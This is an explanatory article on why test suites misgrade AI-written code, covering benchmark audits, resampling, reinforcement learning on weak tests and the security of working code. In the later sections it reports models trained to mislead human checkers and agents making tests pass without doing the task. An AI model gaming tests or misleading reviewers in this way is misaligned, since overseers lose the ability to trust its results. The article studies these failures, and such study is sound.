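The narrow test belongs to Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Pylint includes a program called pyreverse, which draws diagrams of the classes in a codebase. A user complained that pyreverse ignored *type hints*, the notes in Python code that give the type of a value. For code containing `a: str = None`, the user wanted the diagram to show `a : String`. The developer who fixed this wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the test file imports it by name:

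```python
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

The issue doesn't mention `get_annotation`. If a model solves the problem with a function of another name, this line raises an error and Python can't load the test file. None of the tests in the file run, so the patch fails even if its diagrams are correct.

The wide tests come from SymPy, an algebra library. Its function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` looks for whole numbers *x* such that *x*ⁿ and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. According to issue 18212, it missed the answer *x* = 0 when *a* is a multiple of *p*. For example, `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)` should return 0, because 0⁵ and 17 × 17 both leave no remainder when divided by 17. The pull request that fixed this also fixed two other issues and made the function work when *p* is not prime. The pull request's tests cover all three issues,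 but the model receives only the text of 18212. In OpenAI's runs, models often made the fix described in that issue and then failed the tests for the other two.

These faults need different repairs. Pyreverse users don't care what its helper functions are called, so the Pylint test is too strict. The SymPy tests check behaviour that people had asked for, so the tests are reasonable but the description is incomplete. OpenAI later renamed its categories along these lines, calling narrow tests "overly strict tests" and wide tests "underspecified prompts".

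### What the 59.4% refers to

Such tasks remained in SWE-bench Verified even though three engineers had independently reviewed each of the 1,699 candidates in 2024. In 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, selected because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. The percentages below are OpenAI's, and the counts are calculated from them.

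| Main fault | Tasks | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Too narrow | 49 | 35.5% |
| Too wide | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other | 7 | 5.1% |
| Total | 82 | 59.4% |

The 59.4% figure covers only the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, not the whole benchmark. OpenAI chose tasks that o3 often failed, and a model can fail because a test rejects correct patches. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the full 500. The true share could be higher because the audit left out the other 362 tasks, although o3's consistent success on those shows that their tests accept at least some patches. Wu and colleagues likewise consider the sample useful for learning how grading goes wrong, but say that estimating how often it does would require a representative sample.

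The figure also counts tasks rather than patches, and some correct patches will pass a narrow test because they happen to match the original developer's choice. It is also unclear whether the tests are at fault in all 82 tasks. OpenAI says in its summary that they reject correct code, but in describing its method it refers to problems in "test design and/or problem description". OpenAI's second reason for dropping the benchmark was that models had memorised some of the solutions.

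### Other counts of flawed tasks

Wang, Xu and He (2026), in *PAIChecker*, compared the issue with the pull request for all 500 tasks and found a mismatch in 68 (13.6%). This is close to OpenAI's 16.4%, but the two studies counted different faults. In 30 of the 68, the human fix was incomplete or introduced a new bug. In 12, as in the SymPy task, one pull request resolved several issues. The researchers classed only one task as requiring exact wording that the issue didn't give. That task was to make Astropy tell users which required columns were missing from a table, and the test accepted only the original developer's error message.

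The two studies agree more closely on where the flaws are. Wang, Xu and He looked at 131 agents and found 34 tasks that none of them had solved. Of those tasks, 14 (41.2%) had a mismatch, compared with 5.7% of the tasks that more than 100 agents had solved.

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, looked specifically for overly strict tests. They gave two language models the description and tests of each task, and asked whether every reasonable fix by a competent developer who hadn't seen the tests would pass. They flagged a task only if both models answered no, which was the case for 117 of the 500 tasks in Verified (23%) and 258 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro (35%). The 30 highest-scoring submissions to Verified solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others.

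Aggarwal and Hu checked the method on tasks that people had already judged. The models flagged 89% of the tasks with overly strict tests and 4% of the sound tasks. But these were clear cases, and the sound tasks were ones that nearly every leading agent solves, so the error rate on borderline tasks is unknown.

Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether these lists name the same tasks as OpenAI's, because the company published its findings without labels for individual tasks (Ganhotra, 2026, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*).

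### The audit and repair of SWE-Bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended that other developers switch to Scale AI's SWE-Bench Pro, whose designers had anticipated some of these problems. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, experts added a list of requirements to each task, sometimes including the names that new code should use, and people checked that the tests were relevant.

Five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. An automated filter had read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and picked out 286 suspect tasks. Two reviews of those tasks followed:

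- AI agents investigated each task several times. They could run the tests and read nearby code, which sometimes settles a point that the instructions leave open. A researcher then made the final decision, and this route found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark).
- Five software engineers reviewed each task, forming their own view before they saw the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks (34.1%).

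The reviews differed most over tests that check too little. The engineers chose this as the main fault in about 69 tasks (9.4% of the benchmark), and the agents in about 30 (4.1%). The agents may have flagged fewer because an overly strict test produces a failure to investigate, while a weak test produces an ordinary pass. The 30% estimate mixes tasks that cause false rejects with tasks that cause false accepts. It also leaves out any broken tasks among the 445 that the filter passed.

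The benchmark's makers published a repaired version in October. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that they repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and removed 89. Those 480 tasks are about two thirds of the benchmark, far more than OpenAI had called broken, but 247 of them had faults in the grading software or the environment it ran in. Another 141 had tests that required something the instructions never stated.

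One of those 141 tasks was to make Vuls, a security scanner, list the applications installed on a Mac. If the scanner couldn't read an application's name, the instructions were to use its folder name. Two agents did this and reported `Sample.app`, but the hidden test required `Sample` because the gold patch removed the `.app` ending. Dan and colleagues added an instruction to remove the ending. All five systems they tried then solved the task, which no agent had solved in its original form.

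They repaired instructions but did not loosen tests to match them. If a test depended on how the gold patch was written, they removed the task, because explaining the requirement would have given away the solution. When an audit led to a repair, a second engineer who had not seen the original task or the gold patch wrote a solution from the new instructions. They kept the repair only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

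### Stricter and looser tests

Adding tests to a suite can only reduce the number of programs that pass. If every program that newly fails is wrong, the false-accept rate falls without any more correct programs being rejected. But if the person or model writing the tests takes the expected results from one solution, correct programs that behave differently will fail too. This is how Yu and colleagues ended up with tests tied to the gold patch in 53 tasks, even though they meant to accept correct alternatives.

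Loosening a test risks accepting incorrect code, and Aggarwal and Hu measured this risk. They took 2,186 patches that had failed only the fail-to-pass tests on 108 of their flagged tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 then edited the tests to drop requirements that the issue did not specify. The edited tests still had to reject the unrepaired code and accept both the gold patch and the agents' patches that had passed before. Of the 2,186 patches, 1,331 (61%) passed the edited tests.

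Some of these patches clearly deserved to pass. In one issue, Django's login form had stopped including the `maxlength` attribute in its HTML. The original test required Django to store the limit as the integer 255, so it rejected patches that stored the string `'255'`, even though both produce the same web page. The edited test checked the HTML instead, and 22 of the 23 rejected patches passed it.

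Aggarwal and Hu also forced the model to loosen tests on 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 120 of the 417 patches that had failed (29%) then passed. Most of the 120 came from five tasks. The researchers read some of these patches and found that, in four of the five tasks, the patches fixed the reported case but missed a related one, so loosening a sound test had let wrong code pass. Some of the 1,331 patches may be wrong for the same reason. Counting them all as correct would add 33 to 60 solved tasks to each of the top 30 submissions, and Aggarwal and Hu treat that increase as an upper limit.

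Reducing one error doesn't always increase the other. A test that checks the two properties in the `split_bill` docstring avoids both errors, because the docstring states exactly what matters. When an issue asks for something as vague as "a clear error message", a test has to either require specific wording, and so reject other clear messages, or accept some messages that aren't clear.

### What a failing test means

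False rejects hardly changed the chance that a passing program is correct, but they matter much more when a program fails. With π, *a* and *b* as in the earlier Bayes calculation (the share of programs that are correct, and the shares of correct and wrong ones that the suite accepts),

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{fail}) = \frac{\pi(1-a)}{\pi(1-a) + (1-\pi)(1-b)}$$

In the earlier example of 1,000 programs, 30 of the 600 correct ones and 320 of the 400 wrong ones fail, so about 9% of the failures are correct programs. If a better model gets 95% of tasks right and the test suite stays the same, about 48 correct and 40 wrong programs fail. More than half of the failures are then correct programs that the tests reject. Dan and colleagues describe the same trend in practice, where faults in the tasks cause a growing share of agents' remaining failures.

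A failure therefore has at least three possible explanations: the code is wrong, the test is wrong, or the specification is wrong or incomplete. Running the test again can't show which is true. In another Pylint task, the change requested in the issue was to stop keeping data in `~/.pylint.d` and follow a convention that puts such files in `~/.local/share`. The test requires the user's cache directory instead. None of the top 30 submissions passed, and at least one of them had used the location named in the issue. The maintainers may have had a good reason for their choice, since a cache is a sensible place for files that a program can recreate, and in that case the issue is wrong rather than the test. Somebody who knows what the files are for has to decide which one is wrong.

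Such decisions take time. Dan and colleagues' audits flagged 200 tasks (a different 200 from OpenAI's), and 23 engineers spent 404 hours on them, or about two hours per task. Of the 200, 43 needed no change to the task itself.

A benchmark can drop a task when nobody can settle whether the test or the code is wrong, but a development team still has to deliver the change. Suppose the restaurant decides to add its service charge only for parties of eight or more. An existing test for the corrected `service_charge` requires a charge of 1,000 cents for a party of six. The new code rightly fails that test, so someone should update it. If the restaurant had asked only for the charge to be rounded up instead of down, the same failure would mean that the new code had broken the rule about party size. The test report would be identical in both cases. In the first case, a coding agent told only to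 make the tests pass could do so by restoring the old rule.

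## Code selected or trained to pass tests

A coding agent whose program fails a test can easily keep trying until a program passes. The earlier calculations of what a pass shows about a program assumed that the tests played no part in choosing it. If the agent keeps whichever program passes, each further attempt is another chance for a wrong program to pass.

### Fifty attempts at a hard problem

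Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt at a hard problem has a 1% chance of being correct, a 5% chance of being wrong but passing the tests, and a 94% chance of failing them. The test suite is decent, since it passes every correct program and rejects about 95% of wrong ones. With one attempt, the team has a 5% chance of accepting wrong code. Usually the attempt fails, and somebody has to look at the problem.

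Now suppose the model makes up to 50 attempts and the team keeps the first program that passes. All 50 fail with probability 0.94⁵⁰, or about 4.5%. Five of every six passing programs are wrong, so

$$P(\text{wrong code accepted}) = \frac{5}{6}\left(1 - 0.94^{50}\right) \approx 80\%$$

Retrying raised the chance of accepting correct code from 1% with a single attempt to about 16%, but most of the code it produced was wrong and still passed the tests.

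Only one in six accepted programs is correct. That share depends only on how often correct and wrong programs pass, so it is the same after one attempt as after 50, and more computing power can't raise it. For nine in ten accepted programs to be correct, the suite could let through only about one in 900 wrong programs.

A team rarely knows in advance how hard a problem is, but failed attempts suggest that it is hard. Suppose half of a team's tasks are hard, like this one, and half are easy, with each attempt at an easy task correct 90% of the time and wrong but passing 1% of the time. A program that passes on the first attempt is then correct 94% of the time, compared with 65% on the second attempt and 27% on the third. From the fourth attempt on, a passing program is correct little more than one time in six, because nearly all the tasks that still have no passing program are hard. The test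 report looks the same in every case, so a reviewer needs to know how many attempts came before it.

### The limit on repeated sampling

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this effect on real models. They used the original HumanEval and MBPP tests to choose programs, and the much larger HumanEval+ and MBPP+ suites to judge them. Programs that passed the original tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. For some weak models, the share of passing programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy with a single attempt, so no number of attempts would let them match it.

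They also simulated penalties for mistakes. A correct program earned one point, an accepted wrong program lost a fixed number of points, and finding no passing program scored zero, with no penalty for computing. If a wrong program loses four points, accepting a program that passes is worthwhile only when it is more than 80% likely to be correct. With that penalty, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four of the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. With a large enough penalty, it was best not to use the model at all.

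The optimum is low for the same reason as in the example. Models solve the easy tasks in the first few attempts, and false accepts are more common on the hard tasks that remain. The false-accept rate rose steeply for some models and slowly for others, and Stroebl and colleagues couldn't explain why. A subset of tasks with poor tests caused most of the difference between weak and strong models, so a team with better tests can allow more attempts.

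Stronger tests can greatly raise the share of passing programs that are correct. *HARDTESTGEN* reports that on its hardest contest problems, 17.8% of a small Qwen model's programs that passed an existing dataset's tests were correct, compared with 55.9% of those that passed the paper's own stronger tests. For GPT-4o, the share rose from 63.3% to 82.4%.

Coding agents often revise a failed program instead of starting again, so their attempts aren't independent. An error message might lead an agent to the real fault, or only to a change that satisfies the failing test. The calculation above can't show which is more common.

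### Rewarding false accepts

Reinforcement learning also selects code by its test results, and it makes the model more likely to write similar code. Under the usual all-or-nothing reward, an incorrect program that passes the tests gets the same reward as a correct one. On the hard problem above, five of every six rewards would go to incorrect code.

Occasional random errors in test verdicts do little harm, because they tend to average out over many attempts. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, points out that errors caused by a gap in the test suite don't average out, because the suite accepts the same wrong program every time the model writes it.

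Several teams have measured how much this matters by training the same model twice, with weaker and with stronger tests. *HARDTESTGEN* describes training Qwen3-4B on about 5,000 contest problems with each kind of test. Wang and colleagues, who built CodeContests+, compared their tests with the originals on a model based on Qwen2.5-32B. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) removed unreliable problems from CodeContests and added tests to catch false accepts, then trained Qwen 2.5 7B for correctness rather than speed, once with the old tests and once with the new. The table gives the share of new problems that each model solved.

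| Model and measure | Trained with weaker tests | Trained with stronger tests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, one attempt | 36.95% | 39.42% |
| Qwen3-4B, ten attempts | 57.14% | 64.76% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, easy problems | 95.8% | 96.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, medium problems | 78.6% | 81.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, hard problems | 32.9% | 34.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, one attempt | 43.5% | 46.9% |

Training with the stronger tests gave better results in every row. Qwen3-4B had solved 38.48% of the problems with one attempt before this training, so it scored slightly lower after training with the weaker tests. But that evaluation had only 105 problems, so a difference of 2.5 percentage points could easily be chance. The gap with ten attempts is eight problems.

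None of these comparisons isolates the effect of false accepts. The original CodeContests tests rejected at least 90% of correct submissions on more than 4,000 problems, so the improvement with CodeContests+ may come mostly from rewarding correct programs that used to fail. The stronger tests in *HARDTESTGEN* also rejected fewer correct programs. Chambon and colleagues added slow-running tests as well as tests meant to catch wrong answers. They also graded both models with the stricter kind of suite, which may favour the model trained on it.

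*AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) describes experiments that separated the two errors. In one, the researchers added problems with weak tests to the training set. In the other, they added problems whose tests were unverified or failed the official solution. Either error could make the model settle early on a poor strategy or, in the worst case, make training collapse. Stricter but unreliable tests could therefore remove false accepts but harm training through false rejects. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) proposes giving partial credit for the share of tests passed, so that a correct program doesn't lose its whole reward because of one wrong test.

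### A higher reward without better code

Zhang ran the most careful comparison and found almost no damage. He chose the main analysis before collecting the data, then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 250 MBPP tasks, five times with the original tests and five times with the extra tests from MBPP+.

During training, the model with the original tests earned 8.37 percentage points more reward than the other model. On 292 tasks it hadn't trained on, scored with the extra tests, it was 0.20 points behind, with an upper bound of 0.75 points on the difference. The higher reward therefore reflected easier tests rather than better code, which no one could have known from the training score alone.

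The programs that earned that reward were often wrong, though less often than a simple count of failures on extra tests suggests. In 2,821 cases, a program earned a reward from the original tests but failed the extra ones. Zhang checked every case against written rules and confirmed 48% as genuinely wrong. Most of the others failed because of defects such as extra tests that rejected correct code or used illegal inputs. His first set of rules gave a figure of 69%, which fell as he identified more faults in the tests.

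Training with the weak tests seems to have left these mistakes uncorrected rather than caused them. Untrained copies of the model already made most of them, and the share of rewarded programs with these mistakes didn't grow over the 400 training steps. Two other small models gave similar results, but larger models and longer training may behave differently. MBPP's tasks are also simple, and a weak test suite should do more harm on problems where most of the passing programs are wrong.

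A team can find tasks with weak tests before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and flagged tasks where some of these programs passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. In training, 45.9% of the rewarded programs on the flagged tasks failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks.

### Human evaluators after training

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people who check a program catch what a weak test suite misses, using difficult programming problems from APPS. In a pilot study, people judging programs relied heavily on simple tests they wrote themselves, an average of 2.4 per program. To imitate them, the researchers trained a model with a reward for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. Ten students then judged programs the model wrote before and after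 this training. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it and write tests.

After the model was trained, the students approved its programs 14.3 percentage points more often, although the programs were barely more likely to be correct. They accepted 47.9% of its wrong programs, up from 29.6%, even though they spent slightly longer on each one. The weak reward seems to have caused this. When the researchers rewarded a model for passing the full suite, which averages 34 tests per problem, it wrote more correct programs, and its wrong ones misled people far less often.

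The study used one fairly small model and ten students, so the exact figures may not carry over to professional reviewers. But it is a warning for teams that rely on a quick human check after automated tests, because a reviewer who mostly runs a few simple examples will miss much the same errors as the tests that shaped the code.

Agents have also made tests pass without doing the task, and how evaluators score such runs can greatly change the result. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June, its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if it counted such runs as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust.

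### Hidden tests and repeated use

Tests that were not used to choose or train a program can still measure it without selection bias. Suppose the first suite accepted 600 programs for the hard problem, of which 100 are correct and 500 are wrong. A second suite, which the team held back, also accepts 5% of wrong programs. It accepts all 100 correct programs and 25 of the wrong ones, so 80% of the remaining programs are correct.

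That result assumes the gaps in the two suites are unrelated. If the hidden suite accepts half of the wrong programs that passed the first suite, 250 of them remain, and only 29% of the programs that pass both suites are correct. Hidden tests made by slightly changing the visible ones will probably share many of their gaps.

Hidden tests also provide an unbiased measurement. Stroebl and colleagues note that they would have missed the differences they found if they had used the same tests to choose and grade programs. Zhang likewise needed a separate test suite to discover that the additional reward had brought no improvement.

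The measurement stays unbiased only while its results don't influence the code. If the team sends each program that fails the hidden suite back for another attempt, the hidden suite becomes part of the selection. The two suites together still filter more strictly than either alone, but the team no longer has an independent measure of how well they work.

Hidden tests can become less reliable with repeated use, even if nobody reads them. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a coding agent on the same 100 hidden tasks, and every version would solve exactly half of all such tasks in the long run. If the versions succeed and fail independently, the best of the 20 will solve about 59 tasks on average, purely by chance. A team that picks this version and reports its score overstates the version's ability by about nine percentage points.

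Publishing hidden tests can spoil them faster, as happened with SWE-bench Verified, where models had memorised some of the solutions. A company can avoid this by keeping its tests private, as McCarthy's team does by storing user stories outside the codebase. But if the team uses the scores on those stories to choose which version to keep, it is still selecting on them. It needs to track and limit how often it consults the hidden tests, and write new ones once it has used the old ones for many decisions.

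New tests are easiest to produce when the oracle checks properties, as it can for `split_bill`. If each submission is tested on new random bills, neither an agent nor a training run can fit the code to particular bills. Any mistake in the properties would remain, because every new test would use the same check.

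## Working code that is insecure

If a team's visible and hidden test suites check only whether a program works, a program that works but lets unauthorized users read private files will pass both.

### A function that returns too many files

Suppose the restaurant keeps its menus as text files in a folder called `menus` and asks a model for a function that returns the menu a website visitor requests. A private file, `payroll.txt`, is stored next to that folder.

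```python
from pathlib import Path

def read_menu(name):
    """Return the text of the named file in the menus folder."""
    return (Path("menus") / name).read_text()
```

Two dots in a file path mean "the folder above", so a visitor who requests `../payroll.txt` gets the payroll. Programmers call this weakness *path traversal*. Here are a functional test and a security test for the function, assuming that the lunch menu reads "Soup 6.50" and the payroll contains the word "salary":

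```python
def test_returns_menu():                 # functional
    assert read_menu("lunch.txt") == "Soup 6.50"

def test_stays_in_folder():              # security
    try:
        text = read_menu("../payroll.txt")
    except (OSError, ValueError):
        return                           # refusing is fine
    assert "salary" not in text
```

`read_menu` passes the first test and fails the second. Testing more menus wouldn't expose the flaw, because the function returns every menu correctly, and the functional test already covers every line and branch.

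The functional test checks that the function returns the right result for an input it is meant to handle. The security requirement is that no visitor can get a file from outside the folder, whatever they type. An attacker has a reason to try `../payroll.txt`, but someone testing ordinary use of the website does not.

Code can be insecure even when every result is correct. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that rewrote Django's function for checking a password. If an account has no usable password, the correct answer is "no match", and the agent's function returned it immediately. Django's secure version first runs a dummy check that takes about as long as a real one. Without that delay, an attacker can time the responses to find out which usernames exist, and a test that checks only the answer can't detect the flaw.

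Security tests are also not enough on their own. A version of `read_menu` that refuses every request would pass the security test, so the functional test and the security test have to run on the same program. Dai, Xu and Tao (2026) point out that most studies of secure code generation methods have measured security and functional correctness separately, on different datasets.

### The joint score and the insecure share

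Suppose a model writes *n* programs, of which *p* pass the functional tests and *b* pass both the functional and the security tests. Two measures follow from these counts:

$$\text{joint score} = \frac{b}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{insecure share of working code} = \frac{p-b}{p}$$

The joint score is the share of all attempts that both work and are secure. The insecure share is calculated only among the programs that work. "Secure" means only that a program passed the security tests, and "working" means only that it passed the functional tests.

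The two measures can rank models differently, as they do for two models that Zhao and colleagues ran on the same tasks with the same agent software:

| | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Working | 57.0% | 18.3% |
| Working and secure (joint score) | 11.8% | 6.5% |
| Working but insecure | 45.2% | 11.8% |
| Insecure share of working code | 79% | 65% |

Claude has the better joint score because it solved far more tasks. But 35% of Gemini's passing patches were secure, compared with 21% of Claude's, so a team with one passing patch from each model has more reason to trust Gemini's. The gap remains on the tasks that all the compared models solved, so it isn't just because Gemini solved easier tasks. Averaged over three agents, 30.4% of Gemini's solutions to those tasks were secure, compared with 18.3% of Claude's.

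The paper's abstract reports that 57% of Claude's solutions are functionally correct but "only 11.8% are secure", which means that 79% of the working solutions are insecure. A reader could mistake this figure for 88%, but that share also includes patches that failed the functional tests. A team that accepts whatever passes would have rejected those patches anyway, so it needs the 79% figure.

### Measurements from Copilot to coding agents

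In 2021, Pearce and colleagues found that about 40% of the programs written by GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, were vulnerable. They didn't test whether the programs worked, so this figure covers all the programs, working or not, and can't be compared directly with either measure above.

Many early benchmarks used *static analysis*, in which a tool searches code for known insecure patterns without running it. Such tools can miss most flaws. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) cites a set of Copilot programs in which a static tool found the expected weakness in 18% of cases and people reading the code found it in 74%. Later benchmarks therefore run the program and attack it.

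*CWEval* (2025) introduces a benchmark of 119 tasks in five programming languages. Each task asks for one function that does something security-sensitive, but does not mention security. The tasks cover 31 entries in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software flaw. Functional tests check the intended behaviour, and a security test runs the function on an input designed to trigger the flaw. Each task also has two reference solutions, one that passes only the functional tests and one that also passes the security test, so every task can be solved securely without losing any tested functionality.

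Santos de Moura and colleagues tested 32 models on CWEval, with 100 programs per task. Among the newest flagship models of seven companies, the share of programs that worked but were insecure ranged from 13%, for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to 28%, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. 94% of Gemini's programs worked, so about 66% of its programs both worked and were secure, and about 30% of its working programs were insecure.

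Each of the 392 tasks in BaxBench is to write a complete *backend*, the part of a web application that runs on the server. The graders attack each program that passes the functional tests. According to Santos de Moura and colleagues, the attacks succeed against around half of these programs.

*SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on large existing projects rather than single functions. In each task, an agent receives a C or C++ project as it was just before a developer introduced a memory-safety flaw, and is given the same job the developer had. The 105 tasks come from 41 projects, which average about 555,000 lines of code.

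An agent's patch counts as correct if it gives the same results as the developer's on the project's test suite. The graders then run a program that exploits the developer's original flaw and use a static analysis tool to look for new flaws. The best system, SWE-agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced correct patches for 46.7% of tasks and patches that were both correct and secure for 23.8%.

Patches flagged only by the static tool counted as "suspicious" rather than secure. The researchers inspected 120 flagged pieces of code and judged about half harmless, so the 23.8% may be slightly too low. But suspicious patches made up only 4.9% of all results, too few to account for most of the difference.

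**SusVibes.** "Vibe coding" means describing the software you want and accepting the generated code with little review. In a study first released in December 2025, Zhao and colleagues built a benchmark, SusVibes, to test how secure this code is. They took commits (saved changes) that had fixed security flaws in Python projects, went back to the version before each fix, and deleted the whole feature that contained the flaw. A model then wrote a request for the deleted feature, without any security guidance.

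The functional tests are the ones the vulnerable version passed, and the security tests come from the later fix. For each of the 186 tasks, the researchers confirmed that the vulnerable code passes the functional tests and fails the security tests, and that the fixed code passes both. They also revised security tests that depended on details of the developer's fix. On average, a task has 67 functional tests but only 3.5 security tests.

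The results above are for SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet, which wrote the most working code of the 12 combinations of agent and model. SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro had a slightly higher joint score (12.9%), although only 37.1% of its patches worked.

Endor Labs, a software-security company, runs newer agents on SusVibes tasks. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Code running Fable 5.1 leads the company's ranking, with 87.2% of its patches working and 37.4% both working and secure. Endor Labs' *OpenAI Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol* reports 70.9% and 23.5% on the same two measures for OpenAI's agent.

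The company counts a solution as a failure if the agent seems to have remembered the published fix or found a copy of it. This lowers some models' scores considerably. Anthropic's Opus 5 had a joint score of 46.4% before the adjustment, ahead of Fable 5.1's 41.3%, and 32.4% after it. The adjusted scores depend on the company's judgement of what an agent remembered, which it makes with the help of a language model. Endor Labs also leaves out tasks with overly strict security tests, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those of Zhao and colleagues.

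| Benchmark and system | Working | Working and secure | Insecure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWEval, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 66% | 30% |
| SecureVibeBench, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.7% | 23.8% | 49%, including "suspicious" code |
| SusVibes, SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
| SusVibes tasks at Endor Labs, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.9% | 23.5% | 67% |
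| SusVibes tasks at Endor Labs, Claude Code with Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 57% |

Most generated code is probably less risky than these figures suggest, because all the tasks are security-sensitive. SecureVibeBench and SusVibes contain only tasks in which a human developer had written a vulnerability. That original human code would be graded as working but insecure on every task, so the benchmarks don't show that agents write less secure code than people do. They do show that passing the functional tests is weak evidence of security on tasks like these. The true share of insecure code on these tasks may also be higher than reported, since most of the security tests check for only one known flaw per task.

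### Remedies that break working code

An obvious remedy is to tell the model to write secure code. Zhao and colleagues had already included a general security reminder in their agents' instructions for the results above. They then tried two stronger versions of the reminder with SWE-agent and Claude 4 Sonnet. In one, the agent picked the likely weaknesses from a list before it started. In the other, the researchers told it which type of weakness the task involved.

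| Instructions | Working | Working and secure | Insecure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
| Agent picks likely weaknesses | 50.0% | 14.5% | 71% |
| Researchers name the weakness | 55.4% | 15.1% | 73% |

Both versions made the working code somewhat more secure, but the agent solved fewer tasks. Even when the agent was told the type of weakness to avoid, nearly three quarters of its working solutions were insecure.

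*Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026) found a similar trade-off on CWEval in October. Without extra help, 29.2% of the working programs from four open-weight models failed the security tests. Searching the CWE catalogue for entries relevant to the task and adding them to the model's instructions, a method called *retrieval*, made the code more secure on average, but the code worked less often.

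In one task, for example, the model had to write a JavaScript function that stores a user-supplied value in an HTTP header, a line of information that accompanies a web page. If the value contains a line break, an attacker can use it to add their own headers. In all five attempts, the Qwen model's first version stored the value unchecked. With retrieval, it blocked line breaks but also required the language header to name a single language. Browsers often send a list, such as `en-US, en;q=0.9`, and four of the five attempts failed the functional tests because they rejected such lists.

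A team that measured only security would have counted this change as an improvement. Al Mamun and Uddin's own system, SecGent, improves the search for relevant weaknesses and checks both functionality and security. One agent writes a functional test and a security test before any code exists. Another agent writes the program and tries to repair it if a test fails. The system keeps a repair only if it improves the result on one test without worsening the result on the other. On the header task, four of five attempts passed both of CWEval's tests, which SecGent was not given.

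With Claude Sonnet 5.5, SecGent reached a joint score of 92.1% on CWEval, so the gap between working and secure code can be small on short functions. But the tasks were public before most current models came out, so models may have seen some of them in training. SecGent's approach also depends on a model choosing the right weakness to test for. Even with the improved search, the top five catalogue entries included the relevant weakness only 89.1% of the time.

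Training can have the same side effect as instructions. *CWEval* reports that a model with extra security training produced much less code that was both working and secure than the original model did.

### Whether newer models write safer code

Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues argued in *Smarter, but Not Safer* that security has not kept up with models' ability to write working code. They ran CWEval on four successive versions each of GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama. For more than 90% of tasks, at least one of ten attempts worked, and that share had stopped rising. A smaller share of tasks had a working solution that was also secure. The gap between the two shares narrowed slightly for GPT and Claude, but not significantly for Llama, the only open-weight family they tested.

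Santos de Moura and colleagues responded in October 2026 by testing seven other series of models, including newer GPT versions and five open-weight families. In every series, the newest flagship had a higher joint score than the first. The gap was measured for one attempt and for 50, and every series narrowed it significantly on at least one of these measures, though none closed it. They concluded that newer models write safer code and that Llama had not been representative of open-weight models.

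The two studies agree more than their titles suggest. When only single attempts were considered, the gap for GPT fell from 36.0 to 14.4 percentage points in Cannavale and colleagues' study, and from 30 to 13 for the GPT series in the later study. Single attempts are more relevant here because a team usually accepts one program per task.

Much of the remaining disagreement depends on the measure. Between Google's older and newer flagship models, the share of programs that worked rose from 69% to 94%, and the share that both worked and were secure rose from about 38% to 66%. The gap between these two shares barely changed, from about 31 points to 28, so the newer model writes almost as many insecure working programs as the older one. But the insecure share of working programs fell from roughly 45% to 30%, because more of the newer model's programs work.

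The results for larger tasks are less encouraging. Endor Labs has tested three versions of GPT with Codex on the SusVibes tasks:

| Model | Working | Working and secure | Insecure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63.1% | 21.8% | 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.6% | 22.4% | 64% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.9% | 23.5% | 67% |

Anthropic's latest model, Fable 5.1, wrote code that was both working and secure for 37.4% of tasks, up from 19.6% for Fable 5.0. The insecure share of its working code fell from 67% to 57%. But it also wrote much more working code, so a team that merged everything that passed the functional tests would have merged insecure code for about 50 of every 100 tasks with Fable 5.1, compared with 41 with Fable 5.0. A better coding model can therefore introduce more vulnerabilities even if each passing patch is more likely to be secure, because functional tests reject fewer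 of its insecure patches for not working.

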